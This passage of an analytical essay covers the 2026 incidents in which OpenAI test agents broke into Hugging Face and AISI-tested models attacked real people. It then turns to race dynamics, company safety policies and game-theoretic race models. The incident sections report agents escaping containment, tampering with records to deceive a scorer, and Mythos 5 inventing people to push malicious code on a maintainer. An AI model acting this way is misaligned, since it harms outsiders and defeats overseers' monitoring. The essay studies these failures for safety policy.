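The agents searched for gaps and told each other what they found, so the incidents were not random faults. But the agents also did not behave like a patient insider waiting for the right moment. They crashed a server and left tens of thousands of messages, and as far as Wijk's team could tell, they tampered with records of their actions to deceive the scorer rather than people. The near-misses that accident investigators hope to find were there for weeks, and some of OpenAI's staff had seen them.

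### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. In ten runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

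AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape. It had also switched off filters against misuse and had no monitoring designed for the test. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to grouping the summer's incidents together. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he distinguished OpenAI's agents, which found a way out, from agents at Anthropic and Meta that had internet access by mistake. He said that in all the incidents, nobody was monitoring the agents. At Anthropic, the testers had also told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, which makes those cases look more like ordinary accidents.

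Mythos 5 also often reasoned that the people it targeted in AISI's test were simulated. AISI therefore replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. In October, AISI (2026) reported that this did not lower the attack rate. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's reasons for thinking people were simulated were unsound. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

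The replays were simulations, so a model that disbelieved what AISI told it would have been right. But the model's answers to direct questions make it harder to explain the attacks as a simple misunderstanding.

### Four readings of the same events

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy organisation, compares the Hugging Face attack with the Morris worm. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine, to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread much too fast, and it disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the network. Most of the people who stopped it were strangers who improvised through whatever channels they could find.

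Five weeks later, officials announced a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. It began with four part-time workers. Similar teams took about 15 years to build a wider network, largely because they had to learn to trust each other. The essay concludes that such accidents are inevitable and can be useful, and that governments should prepare to respond to them rather than ban whole categories of experiments.

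The essay borrows Perrow's term, but he did not apply it to accidents that involve serious mistakes, and OpenAI made several. Small flaws at OpenAI did combine in ways nobody had foreseen, but they did so because hundreds of agents were looking for ways to combine them. Unlike the Morris worm, which followed a program that Morris had written, including its bug, OpenAI's agents had no plan written for them and found another route when staff closed one.

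Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, focuses more on who was harmed. In *Downwind of the Labs* (2026), he compares Hugging Face to a town downwind of a chemical plant. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers, those directly affected had at least chosen to install the product, whereas Hugging Face had never agreed to bear the risks of OpenAI's tests. (Mogull slightly overstates the case when he says the two companies had no relationship, since OpenAI was a customer.) The attack therefore imposed an externality on Hugging Face, whose chief executive later asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

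Mogull's remedies fit the industrial comparison less well than the diagnosis does. He advises companies to isolate agents as if they were hostile, monitor them without relying on the agents' own records, and keep a shutdown switch that works without their cooperation. Chemical plants also have barriers and alarms, but engineers don't design them to contain something that deliberately tries to escape.

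Kate Klonick, a law professor, thinks OpenAI presented its own negligence as proof of how capable its models were. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) quotes a security expert who called the attack "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". It recommends mandatory incident reports, independent audits of testing and liability for harm to third parties. It appeared in July, and OpenAI's August account of the missed warnings made the article's case much stronger.

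Klonick concludes that the models "escaped because someone left the door open". AISI's figures suggest that this can't be the whole explanation, because AISI left all seven models a way out, but only two took it. Mythos 5 broke the limits in 9 of 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. Some of those five may have lacked the ability rather than the inclination, but either way the outcome depended partly on the model.

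Scanlon and Egan blame misalignment and see the attack as a warning of worse to come. They point out that cheating is common, since METR found it in at least one in six of leading models' successes on its hardest tasks. Helen Toner, who runs CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, takes a similar view in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026). She calls it an open secret that AI developers expected something like this and don't know how to prevent it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks the attack might be the last major warning, according to Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

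It is uncertain how much the attack reveals about worse outcomes. The agents were trying to get a high score, not to escape human control, and OpenAI could stop them once it knew what they were doing. The attack was probably a "deviation", the mildest degree of loss of control on Apollo Research's scale. It supports a prediction of more serious losses of control only if agents become more capable while remaining just as prone to cross limits. Newer models have behaved better in tests, though researchers disagree about why.

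The four readings do differently on the three tests of absorption:

| Reading | Description | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accident (FAI) | Covers the surprise, but not the agents' search for a way round the limits | Weak, because staff had warnings and could have acted on them | Response teams would limit the damage but would not make attacks less likely |
| Industrial accident (Mogull) | Covers the harm to outsiders, but not the agents' reasoning | Good on containment, silent on why the agents tested it | Strong isolation would help for as long as it held |
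| Negligence (Klonick) | Covers the company's conduct, and plays down the agents' | Good, because stopping the test would have prevented the attack | Audits might have prevented this attack, but the agents would be no better behaved |
| Warning (CNAS, Toner) | Covers both the agents and the company's lack of oversight | Good, though nobody fully understands why training produced such agents | Inspections could start now, but alignment research might not succeed |

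More than one reading can pass the cause test, because OpenAI could have prevented the attack by stopping the test, monitoring it or training the agents differently. The choice between readings matters more for remedies. The remedy implied by Klonick's reading would probably have been enough in July, but researchers doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Scanlon and Egan therefore want more research on alignment, and Toner wants regular tests of the best models that companies use internally, perhaps with inspectors on site, as in large banks.

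### Did rivalry between states play a part?

OpenAI does not list rivalry between states among the causes. Scanlon and Egan mention a race between companies, which may neglect slow work on alignment as they hurry to release models. In the weeks before the attack, the US government was holding back some releases. Klonick notes that the government used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models, and that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request.

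AISI's incident is even harder to attribute to rivalry, since AISI is a public body that tests other people's models and has no product to rush out. It still ran a risky test without proper monitoring, and it admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. Competition between states could have contributed indirectly by speeding up that improvement. But nobody has produced the evidence this explanation needs to pass the cause test, which is evidence that OpenAI's staff would have stopped the test on 27 June, or that AISI would have monitored its agents, if competition had been less intense.

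Even scholars who take the state-centred tool view could learn from these events. An AI attack came from a private company in peacetime, and for several days neither the victim nor the company knew who was responsible. If the victim had been a defence ministry and the agents had come from a rival country, officials might well have mistaken the attack for a hostile act by that country's government. NORAD's false alarms created a similar danger, but those alarms reported attacks that did not exist, whereas here officials would have blamed a government for a real attack it had not ordered.

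### How governments have classed the events

American politicians reacted first. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and be able to shut their systems down. Lieu said that powerful AI systems "can go rogue". Klonick objects that a kill switch is meant for machines that are too powerful, whereas the problem was a careless company. A kill switch also wouldn't have helped during the days when OpenAI didn't know there was anything to shut down. In August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

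The European Commission has used the language of both control and carelessness. In October, Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, announced that the Commission's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), she said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Early in December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or in January. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), people familiar with the plans said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. The Commission's spokesperson would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

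The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it exempts research and testing. The Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026) summarises the dispute over that exemption in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, says the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing. But an unnamed Commission official says it applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the European market, and that Hugging Face has customers there.

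If the official is right, whether the law applies depends on where the damage falls. It could cover the attack on Hugging Face but perhaps not the same agents' break-in at OpenAI, even though the break-in also showed that the company had lost track of what the agents were doing. Companies are under less pressure to disclose internal incidents, because no outsider has been harmed.

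## How rivalry leads states and firms to cut corners on safety

The argument for blaming rivalry is that competitors who would all prefer to be careful can push each other into taking risks, and that AI developers and their governments are in this position. It combines the security dilemma, from the study of war, with the economic idea of an externality. This is a general argument, and nobody has shown that OpenAI would have stopped its test in June 2026 if it had faced less competition.

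### Jervis's security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of the security dilemma in a 1978 article, "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma". A state that feels threatened buys arms to protect itself. Its neighbours can't be sure it only wants protection, so they buy arms too, and everyone ends up poorer and no safer. This can happen even if no state wants a war.

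Jervis argued that two variables determine how bad the security dilemma is. The first is whether offence has the advantage, which it does if a state must spend more than a dollar to offset each dollar a rival spends on offensive forces, or if striking first is better than waiting. The second is whether states can tell offensive measures from defensive ones. A fortress can't be used to invade, for example, but a tank can be used for attack or defence.

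| | States can't tell offence from defence | States can tell offence from defence |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence has the advantage** | Most dangerous, because any military build-up looks like a threat and waiting is risky | Aggression may pay, but peaceful states can show their intentions and get some warning |
| **Defence has the advantage** | States alarm each other, but can protect themselves at a bearable cost | Safest, because states can defend themselves without threatening anyone |

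Security scholars disagree about whether AI favours offence. James Fearon, in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a large lead in AGI would not let a state destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a single strike or build a perfect defence against them. He says the task is too complex, nobody could test the plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or keep its computers off any network. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state could fall behind in AI and still be safe from invasion, so it would have less reason to hurry.

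Governments might not see it that way. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that a government might attack first, even on poor information, if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Karl Mueller similarly argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A false belief that AI favours offence could therefore worsen the security dilemma as much as a true one.

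States have trouble telling offensive AI from defensive AI. They can count missiles, but Kreps points out that progress in AI lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters that outsiders can't easily assess. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that military and civilian uses of AI are often functionally identical.

Even full access to a system might not reveal what it is for. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that during a test, the company's Astra model found two previously unknown flaws in browser software and used them in an attack. OpenAI is telling the software's maintainers about the flaws so they can fix them. A hostile government with the same model could have kept the flaws secret for later use.

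The security dilemma therefore gives states a reason to build AI quickly, but it doesn't fully explain why they would neglect safety. Even bitter enemies usually want each other's weapons to be secure against accidents. Brundage observes that neither the United States nor China would gain anything if the other completely lost control of its AI systems.

### Who pays for a skipped safety step

An externality is a harm that an actor's choice causes to others, and that the actor therefore doesn't take into account. Hugging Face suffered such a harm when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. The race externality is the added risk of AI disaster that a competitor imposes on everyone by cutting safety to move faster. Fear of a rival gives competitors a reason to move faster, and they give too little weight to the risk because other people bear part of it.

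Suppose a state can skip a safety test on a new AI system. Skipping it gains the state 1 unit of advantage over its rival but adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would do the world 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 2 units, which is more than the state gains, so the world as a whole loses.

If the state would bear 30 of the 100, its expected loss is 0.6, and skipping the test leaves it 0.4 better off. The other 1.4 of expected loss falls on people who had no say in the decision. If the state would bear all 100, its expected loss of 2 would exceed the gain of 1 from skipping the test, so it would do better to run it. The state breaks even if its share of the damage is 50.

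Now suppose that a rival state is in the same position and that each state's gain is the other's loss. If both skip the test, their advantages cancel out, but each bears 0.6 from its own risk and 0.6 from its rival's, leaving it 1.2 worse off than if both had tested. A state that went back to testing alone would lose 1 to its rival and still bear 0.6 from the rival's risk, leaving it 1.6 worse off. Neither state therefore has a reason to resume testing first, even though both would prefer that both test.

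The externality explains corner-cutting less well as the disaster becomes more universal. Suppose the disaster would kill everyone, and that the total harm would be 1,000, with 200 falling on the state in question. Four-fifths of the harm would still fall on others, and the externality would be larger than before. But skipping the test would now give the state an expected loss of 4 (2 per cent of 200) for a gain of 1, so even a completely selfish government would have reason enough to run the test.

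A government might still skip the test because it misjudged the risk. If it thought that skipping added only 0.2 percentage points to the chance of disaster, it would estimate its expected loss at 0.4. It might also skip the test because it feared its rival's victory. Suppose it counted losing the race as a loss of 100, half as bad as its own destruction, and thought that skipping the test would make losing 5 percentage points less likely. Skipping would then be worth another 5, for a total gain of 6 against an expected loss of 4.

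Some people do talk about AI in these terms. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance" while the West does not. Better evidence about the dangers of AI might correct a government's misjudgment of them, but it would have much less effect on a government that feared defeat almost as much as extinction.

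The externality explains more about companies than about states, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose skipping a safety test added a 2% chance of a disaster that would cost the world 100 and bankrupt a company worth 5. The company's expected cost from skipping the test would be 0.1, while the world's would be 2. The company's owners and staff would have their own reasons to fear extinction, but the company would have a strong incentive to risk a disaster that most of them expected to survive, such as a long shutdown of hospitals and ports.

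### Brundage's argument about competition

In "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster", Brundage begins by explaining why AI is hard to make safe. Developers train systems on more data than people can carefully review, and they struggle to understand how the systems work inside. Training by trial and error also gives the systems incentives that don't always match human interests. Safety therefore takes great care, but being first brings benefits, so Brundage expects competitors to cut corners.

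He also expected them to have little time. In 2025 he predicted that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every economically valuable task that can be done on a computer better and more cheaply than people.

Competition could contribute in different ways to the four crises Brundage describes. One is a "flash war" between automated systems, which he names after the 2010 stock market flash crash. Armed forces might accept this danger because slower human decisions would put them at a disadvantage.

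A state could start a preemptive war because it feared what its rival was about to build. Terrorists or other criminals could carry out a catastrophic attack because capable models became available before effective safeguards did. Developers could lose control of an AI system because they lacked the time to solve a difficult technical problem. Brundage thinks it is getting easier to build a system that knows what people want, but that making it care what they want is harder.

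The security dilemma explains the two kinds of war well. Terrorist attacks and loss of control look more like externalities, since a company's carelessness could cause either without an army's involvement. Brundage's argument is therefore broader than the usual worry about an arms race, and it gives security scholars a good reason to take loss of control seriously.

Brundage attributes all four crises to "fierce competition and fast-moving technological developments" without separating the two causes. A flash war requires at least two sides, but a developer with no competitors could still move too fast and lose control of its system.

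### Shorter tests

Brundage cites the time companies allowed for outside testing as evidence that they were already cutting corners. In 2025, companies' reports on new models typically described external tests lasting a few days to a few weeks. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held models back for many months. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

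Brundage accepts that better testing by companies is part of the explanation, but argues that if it were all of it, they would have fixed more of the known or easily discoverable problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and Claude Code and other coding tools reportedly cheated on some problems.

This is suggestive but not conclusive. More capable models with more users would probably produce more visible failures even if testing times stayed the same. A company that held a model back for months also may not have spent all that time testing it.

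Brundage also points to weak security. RAND researchers estimated in 2024 that leading companies were years away from reliably defending against sophisticated state attackers, although the companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. The companies seem willing to build such systems before they have adequate safeguards, whatever the reason.

### What the companies' policies allow

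Brundage wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies stating that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Anthropic and Google have since revised theirs, and the current policies differ more than his description suggests.

The most explicit clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which lets the company lower the safeguards it requires for a dangerous capability if another developer releases a system with that capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it was still the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks.

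These conditions make the clause much narrower than a general permission to copy careless rivals, but they would still let the least careful developer influence how careful OpenAI has to be.

This reasoning works better for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist needs only one unguarded model, so if a rival has already released one, a second may add fairly little danger. But a rival's failure to control its system does not make OpenAI's system easier to control. The clause does not distinguish between the two dangers.

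Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company consider how well other public models are protected when it decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. If similarly capable models have few safeguards, releasing another one probably adds little risk. The framework doesn't list this consideration for deploying systems that could automate AI research, where Google worries about misalignment. In both cases, however, Google may accept security against theft that only matches other companies'.

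Google also warns that some safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". It describes this collective problem without committing to relax its own safeguards.

Anthropic has changed its position the most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy makes recommendations for the whole industry, but says "we cannot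 commit to following them unilaterally".

The race externality alone doesn't capture this reasoning. In the worked example, a careful state gave up 1 unit and removed 2 percentage points of risk. Anthropic worries that if it gave up the 1 unit, a less careful competitor would add the 2 points anyway. In that case, even a company that cared about everyone equally might carry on. But the argument depends on the company being more careful than its competitors, which every company has an incentive to believe about itself.

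The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still commits the company to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

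Neither commitment applies when several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners would probably be greatest. Anthropic remains free to pause and says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations, but it no longer promises to do so.

People close to Anthropic and outsiders disagree about how much its safety policy changed. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity, notes that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders still consider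 the change a broken promise. He thinks "competitive pressures" is an oversimplified explanation, though not a wrong one.

Anthropic weakened its promise, but that does not necessarily mean its safety became weaker. The company wrote in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so the change is better evidence of the effects it expected from rivalry than of effects that had already occurred.

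### When companies slow down anyway

Semafor also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no AI company could slow down by itself without help from regulators. OpenAI slowed down on its own that summer, at least briefly. It paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and many other tasks stayed suspended until they met new security rules. The new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

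OpenAI had also paused its largest training run but restarted it on 28 August, so the slowdown lasted weeks rather than months. At the time, the company also had early signs that Astra might be good enough at hacking to require stronger safeguards during development. The attack had probably made OpenAI bear more of the consequences of carelessness, through damage to its reputation and the threat of regulation. That would fit the externality argument, but it also shows that competition doesn't completely determine how fast a company moves.

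An arms race does not have to lower safety standards. Khlaaf and Myers West point out in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that American engineers developed some of the first formal risk limits for nuclear technology during the Cold War. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed that nuclear power should kill at most about 100 people per million each year, which he considered comparable to the ordinary risks of daily life. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now use talk of an arms race as an excuse to abandon such limits.

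Their example shows that governments and engineers have a choice. But Starr's limit applied to power stations, which mattered less to the contest with the Soviet Union than weapons did. The nuclear forces Sagan studied also had safety rules but still had serious accidents and false alarms.

### Kreps's case for a faster race

Kreps agrees that rivalry can be dangerous, but blames uncertainty more than speed. From 1945 to 1962, Kreps writes, the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. A long, secretive period of AI development could produce similar crises, so Kreps wants states to move faster and to disclose test results and the computing power they use.

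This would only partly solve the problem Jervis described. Published test scores would show how capable a rival's system was, but not whether the rival intended to attack with it. Kreps also accepts that a state that opened up while its rival stayed secretive might be at a disadvantage. The RAND editors also ask whether competition itself makes openness less likely. If it does, states might move as fast as Kreps recommends without the openness that is supposed to make that speed safe.

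Kreps and Brundage also differ on timing. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so a faster race could still leave years for testing. Brundage expected something similar by the end of 2027, which would leave very little time.

A faster race could make loss of control more likely, even if Kreps is right that it would make war less likely. Openness might reduce both risks, because governments could notice a rival taking unusual risks and object. But knowing how well a rival's system performs would not give anyone more time to learn how to control it.

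### Who is racing whom?

Some researchers doubt that the United States and China are racing to AGI at all. The Transformer article draws on joint work by its author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, which traces how the American technology industry has promoted the idea. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times.

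Chinese policy gives much less support to the story of a race to AGI. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on using AI throughout the economy and doesn't mention AGI. The latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government hasn't concentrated computing power as a serious national AGI project would require. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI, and a secret government project would be unlikely to appear in a five-year plan.

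Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could become true if enough people acted on it. The security dilemma works the same way, because it depends on what governments believe, so his work doesn't show that rivalry between states is harmless. But if he is right, American companies that wanted government contracts and light regulation helped create the fear now used to justify their haste.

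That fear has affected debates over regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In May 2025 the US House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but it did not become law.

Abiri doubts that such sacrifices would bring much advantage, because AI advances spread quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. An article in Lawfare adds that the competition has no end point. If the lead in the worked example were worth only 0.5 because it wouldn't last, even a state that bore 30 of the damage would not benefit from skipping the test. A government could skip the test by mistake because it overestimated the value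 of a lead or because it underestimated the danger.

Fear of China hasn't prevented all regulation. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on advanced AI, and GovAI notes that these laws built on the companies' own safety policies.

Almost all the evidence of corner-cutting so far concerns companies. When the three companies' policies discuss how competitors affect safeguards, they refer to other developers rather than other countries. Brundage also attributes the corner-cutting he saw to competition between companies, though he expects governments to face similar pressure as they adopt AI for national security.

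A government could stop domestic companies from cutting corners to outcompete each other by requiring all of them to run the same safety tests. Rivalry between states matters here mainly because it gives governments a reason not to impose such a rule. The security dilemma, a theory centred on states, may therefore better explain why governments tolerate corner-cutting than why companies do it.

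## What formal models of an AI race assume and show

In the example of the skipped safety test, rivalry left both states worse off only because of the numbers chosen. With other numbers, both would have run the test. Game theorists study such problems by specifying the players, their options and how much they value each outcome. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change alone. Their models of AI races differ on whether competitors have to be reckless, largely because they use different assumptions about the disaster.

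### Racing to the precipice

Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

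A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by D and chooses safety s. The other team can win only if its own safety is below s − D, so by winning it can expect a payoff of just under s − D. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), because the leader's AI succeeds with probability s and is then worth 1 − e to it. Overtaking the leader therefore pays only if:

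s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e

The leader can take precautions up to D/e without tempting its rival to overtake. Any more would lose it the race, and any less would add risk for no gain. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, with an upper limit of 1 because no team can be more than completely safe. (Riskier outcomes can also be stable if the team behind chooses a safety level so low that it would rather not win, but the paper leaves these out.)

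With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If enmity rises to 1 and the lead stays the same, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader takes every precaution and there is no risk.

The trailing team never wins in this version of the game, but it still makes the race dangerous. In the first case, both teams would be better off if the leader took full precautions and still won. The leader would get 1 instead of 0.4, and the trailing team would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But if the leader took full precautions, the trailing team could do even better by choosing a safety level just under 0.8 and winning.

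The paper also has formulas for the average risk when capabilities are random numbers between 0 and an upper limit, μ. The higher μ is, the more the race depends on skill and the less a team gains by cutting precautions. With μ at 1, dropping every precaution makes up for the largest possible gap in skill, and the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
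|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity makes the race more dangerous in every row. More teams usually do too, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. When μ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five.

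Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised to find that the race is safest when teams don't know even their own capabilities. They thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. They conclude that danger increases as teams learn more about each other, but their formulas don't fully support this. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is lower when both capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own.

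Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but drastically reduce safety to win when they discover they are close. They find public information usually less risky than private information. Kreps's proposal that states disclose their test results might therefore reduce competition in a one-sided race but lead states in a close race to cut safety.

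### Races that take time

Real developers can change their minds during a race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides the race into rounds, with a small benefit in each round and a large prize at the end. Safe players give up some payoff and move at a speed of 1. Unsafe players move faster but risk being detected, and they also risk a setback that wipes out their winnings. Players tend to copy strategies that have worked for others, so the model predicts which strategies will spread.

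Suppose the prize is close and unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. If everyone is unsafe, they all reach the prize sooner but may lose it to a setback. They still do better than if everyone were safe when 1.5 × (1 − the risk of a setback) is more than 1, which means a risk below 33 per cent. But a player can also gain by being unsafe while others are safe, so unsafe behaviour spreads whenever the risk is below 78 per cent.

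Regulation helps only when the risk of disaster from ignoring safety is between 33 and 78 per cent. Above that range players choose safety anyway, and below it Han and colleagues think safety rules would hold back progress that benefits everyone. If the prize takes many rounds to win, the benefits of each round matter more and safe behaviour spreads more easily.

The case against regulation at low risk depends on measuring welfare by the players' average benefits. This measure leaves out bystanders, who could bear most of the harm from a real disaster. The model also assumes that an unsafe player can lose no more than its winnings, which could describe a failed product reasonably well but not human extinction.

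*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) gives states a payoff of 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster. Each payoff is 1 less than in the 2013 model, so the preferences are the same. Unlike in that model, states can wait, and as they learn more they can deploy either a more powerful version of the technology or a safer one.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind waits if hostility is moderate or if the state isn't very capable. If hostility is high and the state has a real chance of winning, it gambles on technology it doesn't yet understand. A close race can then be safer than one with a clear leader. The 2013 model gives the opposite result when capabilities are public, because the team that is behind can't win by luck.

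Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can lead to more disasters. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20 per cent, neither deploys it until one of them has fully mastered the technology. Reducing the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

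In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. The heads of several rival companies supported the idea. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down together without government intervention.

In one model of an AI race, each firm can change its speed at any time, up to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. If the more advanced firm goes above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits.

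The firms race if the risk of disaster is low. If it is high, they can keep pace with the threshold, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, and a firm can't secure the safer one just by slowing down, because the result also depends on how its rival responds.

In the paper's formulas, whether firms pace or race depends heavily on how fast safety research advances. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and the risk is constant above the threshold. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, pacing becomes possible once the rate of disaster reaches 0.5 per unit of time, and constant racing stops being an equilibrium above a rate of 1. At 90 per cent of top speed, these rates fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms give up much less by waiting.

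Pacing is harder when firms can hide their newest models for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Openness helps here because the firms can respond to what they learn. The teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can't threaten to speed up later if a rival cheats.

### When restraint becomes stable

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines the dilemma in the usual way, as a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Whether the AI race fits this definition depends on what the players believe about the dangers.

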